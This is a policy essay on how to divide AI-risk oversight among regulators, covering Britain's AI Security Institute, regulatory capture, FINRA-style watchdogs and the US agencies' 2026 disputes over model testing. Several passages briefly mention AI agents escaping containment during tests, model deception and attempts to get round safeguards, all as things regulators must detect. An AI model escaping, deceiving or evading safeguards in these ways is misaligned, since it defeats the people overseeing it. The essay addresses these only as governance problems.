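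| Staff on complaints / laboratories | Cases resolved per year | Value of those cases | Yearly chance of a disaster | Expected yearly loss | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1,000 | £50 million | 1.0% | £100 million | 90% |
| 80 / 20 | 1,300 | £65 million | 1.4% | £140 million | 87% |
| 100 / 0 | 1,400 | £70 million | 2.0% | £200 million | 82% |

If the regulator moves 30 inspectors from laboratories to complaints, its published results improve by 30%. Each year the public gains £15 million from the extra cases but loses £40 million in expected damage, a net loss of £25 million. Hardly anyone would notice this loss, because even with no laboratory inspectors the regulator would have an 82% chance of going a decade without a disaster, and its head could take credit for that record.

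The answer changes if the two kinds of work help each other. Suppose the complaints team found so many leads about careless developers that moving the 30 inspectors raised the yearly chance of a disaster only to 1.1%. The move would then be worth making, because it would cost £10 million and gain £15 million. Supporters of a single agency therefore need to show that work on one harm makes work on the other easier, not just that the harms have similar causes. Such a benefit is plausible for scams run by AI agents, but less so for unfair loan decisions.

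Under the theory, an agency could also neglect present-day harms in favor of catastrophic risks. Someone who is refused a loan may never learn that a biased model was responsible, so discrimination is hard to count. An institute can easily count the models it has tested for hacking ability. If its funders judged it by that number, it would probably neglect bias.

### AISI changes its name and drops bias

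Britain's AI Safety Institute started with a broad remit. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office.

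In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave several reasons:

- The new name better reflected AISI's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.
- The AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months.
- The change matched what the public expected of such an institute.
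- Kyle's own department was already dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

Loss of control stayed within AISI's remit. Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms AISI was dropping, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned instead that AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory would turn the government's attention to military uses of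 frontier AI.

These events are weak evidence that catastrophic risks crowd out present-day harms. Fraud and child abuse images are present-day harms, and AISI now has a team for them. Kyle also insisted that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, AISI may have done little work on bias in the first place. Its staff could have neglected bias, as the theory predicts for a goal that is hard to measure, or they could have never seen it as their job. Figures for staff time spent on bias before and after February 2025 would help settle the question.

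Giving the work on bias to another part of government was reasonable, but a bigger problem arose in July 2026, when the government abolished Kyle's department. Kyle's letter is therefore no longer a guide to who is responsible for the work on bias that AISI gave up.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract the public?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. Their three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States but including 1,500 in Britain. Some people read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing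 various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment asked all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people still thought immediate harms were more likely, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that people had become less worried about those harms.

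The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect. The catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study supports this for the effect of a few headlines on people's opinions, but it does not show that one agency can pursue both goals without neglecting either. A person can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but an agency that moves 30 inspectors to complaints has 30 fewer in the laboratories. The experiments also measured reactions to one set of headlines, not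 the effects of years of news coverage, and took place two years before the Hugging Face attack.

Public opinion is better evidence of the pressure politicians will put on an agency. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to help campaigners mobilise the public. They found that concern rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If voters care most about these harms, ministers will probably ask an agency about them most often.

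Bias was among the harms that most concerned Hoes and Gilardi's survey participants, so public concern, one of Kyle's reasons, is a poor argument for dropping it. People may still want a different body to deal with bias, but the study did not cover that.

### Britain's argument in autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill that would set up a new statutory oversight system (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). Around the same time, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

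Neither side had achieved much. The government once planned a bill on "tomorrow's models, not today's", but never introduced it. A witness criticised the planned bill, in evidence on the UK Parliament website, as too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. On present-day harms, Rough notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make AI safety regulations, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but that they had not used the power by mid-October. If one concern had been crowding out the other, supporters of the dominant concern should have had more success. A simpler explanation is that ministers were reluctant to regulate AI at all.

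The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at a Labour Party conference event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. Narayan argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban. Copyright also gives little protection against models trained abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its British case against the AI company Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK.

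Sobel's proposal resembles a remedy Biber discusses, in which lawmakers take a decision back from an agency. In 1964 Congress reserved for itself the power to create or abolish protected wilderness areas, partly because critics thought the Forest Service cared too much about timber. If Parliament banned superintelligence, no regulator would have to weigh that danger against the complaints it handles every day. But somebody would still have to check that developers obeyed, and Parliament would have to revise the definition of superintelligence whenever it became outdated. Congress has had to pass dozens of laws to add wilderness areas or change their rules.

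The human rights committee's approach could lead to a single regulator for everything. At a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti pointed out that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, according to Computer Weekly. The comparison is useful because medicines regulators deal with both common side effects and rare deaths, often using the same trials and reports. But a disaster that an AI regulator prevents leaves no record, unlike even a rare patient death. The regulators at the hearing preferred a stronger coordinating body.

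A single British AI regulator would probably shift its effort towards handling complaints, as in the numerical example, because MPs regularly hear from constituents who have lost money or been refused a service, but won't receive complaints about an escape that didn't happen.

### Three ways to protect the neglected task

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate divisions with protected budgets | Managers cannot move staff from one task to the other | One chief still decides what gets attention |
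| Separate agencies that share testers | Each agency has its own main goal | The testers have to choose whose work comes first |
| A legal duty to report on both tasks | Prevention becomes easier to see | Staff may chase the numbers they have to report |

**Protected budgets** would prevent the staff transfer in the example. Holmstrom and Milgrom give some support for separate divisions, since in their model it is best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The complaints team could then have firm targets without tempting the laboratory inspectors to do easier work. But a budget cannot protect the chief's time, and *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) warns that separating conflicting missions inside an agency can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

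**Separate agencies** would go further. Britain already has regulators for data protection, equality and finance, so a new frontier regulator could leave bias to them and use AISI's testers when necessary. The other regulators could use the testers too, which would restore some of the help with bias that AISI was originally meant to provide. But Biber observes that when agencies split up conflicting goals, whoever coordinates them inherits the conflict. If the data protection regulator wanted 40 lending models checked this month and the frontier regulator wanted one laboratory watched all year, AISI would have to choose. Reserving a share of testing hours for each regulator would help, though an emergency might still use up everyone's share.

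Separation can also cause long delays. Biber cites the expansion of the Port of Oakland in California, which needed permits from several agencies with narrow goals. Years of reviews and lawsuits failed to settle whether and how the port could dredge San Francisco Bay. An AI developer could face similar delays if one regulator could block a model for bias and another for weak containment.

**A duty to report** is the cheapest of the three. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. By 2002, agencies were producing about 500 statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. The law made environmental damage harder for them to ignore, though critics complain that it creates too much paperwork and litigation.

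An AI agency could report how many laboratories it had inspected, which containment failures it had found, how long developers took to fix them and how many near misses developers had reported. Lawmakers could then consider these figures alongside the number of complaints resolved. The agency could still improve its figures by inspecting the easiest laboratories, much as the teacher in South Carolina improved the test scores, so an outside auditor would need to choose some of the inspections and check the results.

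Britain would probably do best to leave discrimination with the existing regulators, reserve some of AISI's testing time for them, and require a yearly public report on both kinds of harm. That report could also track progress on the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found. If Parliament prefers a single regulator, it should protect the budget for laboratory inspections from the start, because complaints will arrive as soon as the regulator opens.

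## Would a single owner be captured by industry or by politicians?

A protected budget would keep inspectors in the laboratories, but it would not stop them from being too lenient with the companies they inspect. A regulator for frontier AI would oversee about five very rich companies that know far more about the technology than it does. It could come to serve those companies instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. It could also serve politicians who want to help a favoured company or punish a critic.

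### How capture works

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of industry capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies have a lot at stake in a rule, while each member of the public has very little. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies £200 million each and would be worth £20 to each of Britain's 69 million people. The rule is worth having because its total benefit of almost £1.4 billion exceeds its total cost of £1 billion. But hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend the rule for the sake of £20, while each company would gladly spend millions to defeat it.

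Stigler also thought that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A captured AI regulator might therefore be too lenient with the big laboratories or too strict with newcomers.

**Dependence on company information** can lead to capture without any bribe. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a government that pays a regulator to report on a company. The government pays *m*, exactly what the regulator's own study would cost, so a regulator that does the study breaks even. The company then offers the regulator a less accurate study for free. The government cannot tell the two studies apart, so a regulator that passes on the company's study gains *m*, and the company gains from the errors.

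One example is the US workplace safety agency, which relied on industry consultants in 1974 when it regulated vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic. The consultants estimated that companies would have to spend $1 billion to comply. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

An AI regulator would face the same temptation because running its own tests would require costly computing and staff. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, paying 15 engineers would use up all of CAISI's 2026 funding.

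**Staff moving between regulator and industry** are a more familiar worry, because an inspector who hopes to work for an AI company may not want to annoy it. Agrell and Gautier consider the evidence for this weak, and note that only a small fraction of junior and mid-level regulators seek or get jobs in the industry they oversee. But the studies they cite are from 1983 and 1992, and the gap between regulators' pay and pay at AI companies may be a much stronger temptation. A ban on hiring from industry would also exclude people who have worked at a frontier laboratory and know where to look for problems.

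**A shared outlook** is harder to detect because the officials are sincere. An official who works with a company's engineers every week may start to see the company's problems as they do. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes this cultural capture. Its example of industry influence is a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for high-risk general-purpose AI narrowly.

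According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulator, and a few of them hold most of the resources. All of this is true of frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central regulator would face pressure from other groups as well as AI companies. Lawyers, universities, media companies and others whose income AI threatens might want it to keep AI out of their fields. They would have less reason to lobby a regulator that dealt only with how laboratories test and contain their models.

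### What would prove it

People often call a regulator captured when they simply dislike its decisions. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard. To prove capture, one has to:

1. say what the public interest required, in a way that others can challenge;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

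Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to prove capture. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill and got the result they wanted. But independent researchers disagreed about whether the bill served the public, and Newsom gave his own reason for the veto, that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. Proving capture would also require evidence that the companies' lobbying caused the veto.

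Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulator still does more good than harm. Inspections that missed some of what the laboratories did wrong could still be much better than none.

### The evidence from AI

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mostly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research. These are informed opinions about how capture could happen, not evidence that it has, and they predate most of the events of 2025 and 2026.

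Election spending has since become much larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, more than CAISI's funding for the year, to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Both sums date from early in the midterm campaign, so the final totals were probably higher.

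The spending meets part of Carpenter and Moss's third test, because companies are clearly trying to influence policy, but they want different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that could block model releases from the day it opens, whereas Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body that starts with voluntary reviews. A regulator can use this rivalry, because each company has a reason to point out what the others are doing wrong. The rivalry is less useful when a rule would cost all of them money.

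### One target or several?

If one agency owns the risk, a company has to win over only one set of officials. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that dividing the work between regulators can make secret deals less attractive.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how. Suppose a company has one damaging secret about how it trains its models and another about how it contains them. Keeping both is worth £30 million to the company, but once one is out, keeping the other is worth only £10 million. An inspector who finds both can demand up to £30 million for silence, perhaps in the form of a well-paid job later. Suppose instead that two inspectors find one secret each, and neither knows what the other has found or reported. To be certain that the company will agree, each can ask for only £10 million, because the other secret may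 already be out, so together they can get £20 million. A government that rewards inspectors for disclosing what they find can therefore keep them honest for £20 million instead of £30 million.

The result depends on assumptions that only partly fit frontier AI:

| Assumption | Does it hold for a few rich AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Each regulator has different information | It could, if one inspected training and another containment |
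| The regulators do not know what the others have found | No, if a coordinating body has them share everything |
| Each asks only for what the company is sure to accept | Unclear; someone might gamble on a bigger reward |
| Dividing the work does not make regulators worse at finding secrets | Doubtful, because there are so few experts |
| Capture takes the form of a deal | Often not; a shared outlook or free information needs no deal |

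The second assumption complicates the case for several regulators joined by a council. As the council gets them to share more information, they understand the risk better, but they also become more like a single regulator in Laffont and Martimort's model.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study a case closer to loss of control. A company can spend money on precautions that make an accident less likely, and the public cannot see whether it has. The precautions are worthwhile for society if

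D ≥ ψ ÷ Δπ

where D is the damage from an accident, ψ is the cost of the precautions and Δπ is the amount by which they reduce the chance of an accident. If better containment costs £50 million and cuts the chance by one percentage point, it is worth paying for when an accident would do at least £5 billion of damage. But a company that could never pay for £5 billion of damage has less reason to spend the £50 million, so somebody has to check.

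When one body checks a company both before and after an accident, the company can spread its favours over many occasions, making each one smaller and easier to hide. If a separate body investigates accidents, an inspector who accepted a favour has to worry that it will expose both the company's carelessness and the deal. Hiriart and colleagues find that this separation makes investigations more likely and capture harder. They point to Canada, where the transport department once set the rules for airlines, licensed them and investigated their crashes. Doubts about the department's independence led the government to create a separate safety board.

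This is a better argument for dividing the ownership of AI risk than the 1999 result, because it requires only two bodies and applies even if they have the same information. However, a separate investigator can investigate only the accidents it knows about. Plane crashes are public, but a company may be the only one to know that an agent escaped during a test. The investigator therefore needs a law that makes companies report such incidents.

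Dividing the work further could help the companies, because a laboratory could send more lawyers and engineers to every meeting than a small agency employs. Hiriart and colleagues also cite work by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who found that bribery can become excessive when several officials control the same firm and each demands a separate bribe. Hiriart and colleagues find that result more convincing for countries with weak institutions, so the bigger danger in Britain and the United States is that companies will outspend the agencies. Two well-staffed bodies, one that inspects and one that investigates, would probably resist the companies better than a single agency or a dozen small ones.

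### An industry-funded watchdog

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body that the AI industry would mostly pay for. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the AI version would work:

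- **Who is covered.** Any developer whose model passes certain benchmarks, which the body would set and update. Other developers would be exempt.
- **Who runs it.** A board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.
- **What it tests.** Abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, attempts to get round safeguards, and signs of deception. It would work with federal agencies where tests touch on national security.
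- **When.** Companies would share models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, which would be a remarkable power for a private organisation. Hassabis hoped it would open within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

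Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and nobody had settled how to fund it. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a lobbyist's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, described the idea as still under consideration in early September. The voluntary accord that six companies signed later that month did not create such a body.

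*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists the proposal's admirers in the industry, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Their support is a reason for suspicion, but they might also support a sensible safety rule, particularly after the government's abrupt interventions in June.

FINRA's own record is a better reason to worry. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG, a consultancy, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, so it may have an interest in finding fault, but it is still striking that FINRA labelled none. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

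An AI version of FINRA would be easier to capture. FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, so it can withstand opposition from any one of them. If five laboratories paid for the AI body, each would supply perhaps a fifth of its budget. The laboratories would also help design the first tests, which is close to the situation Agrell and Gautier describe, though Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests eventually.

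Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, think the model could work if its designers solve five problems first:

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| **Independence:** companies would pay their own examiners, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis | Use no industry money to write safety standards; let companies pay for shared testing tools; give the testing to institutions that serve the public interest |
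| **Access and talent:** companies decide what testers see, and most experts work for companies | Put several years of funding and access in one agreement; create stable careers with rules on conflicts of interest |
| **National security:** test results could be valuable to spies | Agree in advance who sees what, with a small cleared group to pass on intelligence |
| **Legitimacy:** allies and the public may not trust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups; protect money for tests on privacy and rights |
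| **Measurement:** the science is immature and models keep changing | Certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring, and call early results provisional |

Nguyen and colleagues would give the testers access to models that companies use only internally. This would fix the largest gap in Hassabis's plan, which is that a review before release comes too late for dangers like the Hugging Face attack.

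Their proposal to protect independence with neutral money is right in principle, but it doesn't say who would supply the money. Congress could, but it could also take the money away. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law, so that no single laboratory could threaten the budget. This is better than direct contributions, but some of the biggest sellers, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop frontier models.

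Thomas would also have independent members outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public members and 10 from industry. But Thomas would require each new independent member to win a majority in each group. That would keep out people the industry fears as well as those it doesn't respect. A better safeguard is the proposal to let a government supervisor write a rule if the body fails to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

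In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes splitting up the private body. One set of evaluators might test hacking risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another might test biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them, and the government would still decide whether to punish a company or block a model. Competing evaluators might develop better tests, but Frazier acknowledges that companies could also look for the most lenient evaluator. Loss of control belongs to neither the cybersecurity agency nor the health department, so under this plan it would either fall to CAISI or again have no owner.

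### Political control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A regulator that resists industry can still do what a politician wants. Congress used to guard against this by letting the president dismiss members of some commissions only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025 because their service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, investigates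 businesses and takes them to court.

An AI commission with real powers would do all of these things, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will, whatever the statute said. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld protection from removal for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI regulator would have no such history. The court also left open the possibility of protection for members of bodies that exercise no executive power. A commission that only studied accidents and advised Congress might qualify, but it could not order a company to do anything.

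The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress can still require Senate confirmation of the commission's members, set a quorum, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. On a commission of three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote requirement would stop the president's party from acting alone. But it would also let two members block an urgent order to shut down a dangerous model.

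A minimum attendance rule also lets a president stop the commission from acting by dismissing enough of its members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for much of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox.

A commission may make better decisions than a single director inside the Commerce Department. A dissenting member can also tell the public what went wrong, unless the president has already dismissed them.

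Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from a private board, whose members the president cannot remove. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that this makes the model unconstitutional, because people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and FINRA's staff are not. Courts have not gone that far. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

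Even if Morgan is wrong, a private body offers limited protection from political control. The more power it has over companies, the more government supervision the courts are likely to require, and the president controls the supervisor. A private board could test models and publish its findings without much interference, but it could not safely make the final decision on whether a model goes on sale.

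Dividing AI risk among several federal agencies would not prevent political capture either, since one president can now dismiss the heads of nearly all of them. It may make industry capture harder, but protection against the White House has to come from people the president cannot dismiss, such as judges, members of Congress and state attorneys general. This is a good reason for a federal AI law to leave the states' powers in place. California was able to sue OpenAI without federal permission. At the federal level, CAISI lost its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic.

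Parliament could give a British regulator stronger legal protection, because the ruling concerns only the US Constitution. But British ministers also influence regulators. In January 2025 they replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. Such an appointment raises fears of both political control and industry capture, although a former executive may also spot tricks that a career official would miss. If the law required an AI regulator to publish its test results and its reasons for major decisions, outsiders could judge such an appointment by what the regulator then did.

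## Do agencies that share a risk cooperate or compete? The United States in 2026

Dividing responsibility for AI risk between agencies can make it harder for companies to capture regulators, but the agencies then have to agree on who does what. In 2026 several parts of the US government wanted to test frontier models before release, and they spent months arguing over which should be in charge.

### When overlap helps and when it backfires

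The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers give aircraft backup parts because any single part can fail. Landau argued that duplicate agencies can protect a government in the same way, so reformers should not always treat them as waste. For this to work, the agencies have to be independent enough that whatever breaks one leaves the others working.

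Suppose three agencies check a model for a danger, and each misses it 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A single, more careful agency that misses it 10% of the time would do much worse.

But agencies may behave differently when they know that others are checking too. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan uses guards at nuclear sites to explain how backups can fail. Each guard may relax because others are on duty. Managers may take more risks because they feel well protected. And every extra guard is one more person who could help a thief from the inside.

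| Who checks | How often each misses the danger | How often all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| One careful agency | 10% | 10% |
| Three agencies that stay alert | 20% | 0.8% |
| Three agencies that relax | 50% | 12.5% |

The three agencies would do worse than the careful one only if each relaxed so much that it missed more than about 46% of dangers. A shared blind spot is probably a bigger problem for AI, since every tester depends on what the developer reveals. If 5% of dangers are in material that no agency sees, three alert agencies together miss about 5.8%, and adding more agencies could not bring that below 5%.

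Overlap also blocks more safe models when each agency can stop a model by itself. If each of the three wrongly stops 5% of safe models, again independently, about 14% of safe models are stopped by at least one agency.

Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a politician who can give the same task to several agencies. Duplication helps when the agencies do not share the politician's goals, because a second agency may do what the first one won't. It is less useful when one agency does share those goals, because that agency may leave the work to the others. A president's reasons for adding testers therefore depend partly on whether the president trusts the existing ones.

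### The fight over who tests

CAISI was already testing models when Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Testing suddenly became a much more important job.

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. CAISI's staff got no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

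The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three camps:

- **Commerce officials** wanted to keep the testing in a civilian agency. They argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spy agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would distrust the results.
- **National security officials** wanted intelligence agencies to examine models that could find and exploit software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence.
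- **Pro-industry aides** feared that any regulation would slow down American companies.

*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report in which people involved called the dispute a "knife fight". Officials also contradicted each other in public. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy.

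Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying it might weaken America's lead in AI. The draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, reportedly persuaded him to wait. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The cancellation therefore seems to have had more to do with how strict the review should be than with who would run it.

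### What the June order gave each agency

Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; shares responsibility for designing the tests and the voluntary framework |
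| National Security Agency (NSA) | Shares responsibility for designing both; its director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Shares responsibility for designing both; directs civilian agencies to strengthen their defences |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted on both, and on which models to cover |
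| Commerce, through the head of NIST | Consulted on both |
| CAISI | Not mentioned |

Even this small role was a gain for Commerce. The May draft had left the department out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR.

Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), calls the arrangement a "three-headed hydra". Remler thinks it reflects the nature of the technology but will inevitably cause friction, and is puzzled that CAISI is not at least a co-lead. Vivek Chilukuri, a colleague of Remler's, points out that the order has no rule for cases where a company and the government disagree about whether it covers a model.

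Treasury's prominence surprised people because it had done little work on AI policy before Mythos. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributes the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's activity on the subject. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Treasury was also one of the few places with enough capacity left. CISA, a more obvious choice, had lost about a third of its staff since 2025. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and finds it unclear who should do technical work such as designing the tests.

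The order does little about loss of control. It deals with models' hacking abilities, and James Sanders of CNAS notes that it applies only to models a company plans to release. He thinks it might even encourage more internal use.

### CAISI goes quiet and Commerce acts alone

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. According to Gold, CAISI also had to stay away from interagency meetings.

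The halt had critics in the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd pointed out that CAISI had reported serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish again and work alongside the NSA.

The order made Commerce only a consultant on testing, but the department still had other powers. On 12 June, three days after the report about CAISI, it imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.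 Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one that covered every foreign national.

The June order could not prevent this, because one of its final clauses leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. Commerce did not need agreement from Treasury, the NSA or CISA, and the new tests weren't ready yet.

Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's models with Bessent, although he did not oversee AI testing, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had heard only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and says other public models could find them too. Anthropic had also spent weeks before the launch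 testing Fable's safeguards with the US government.

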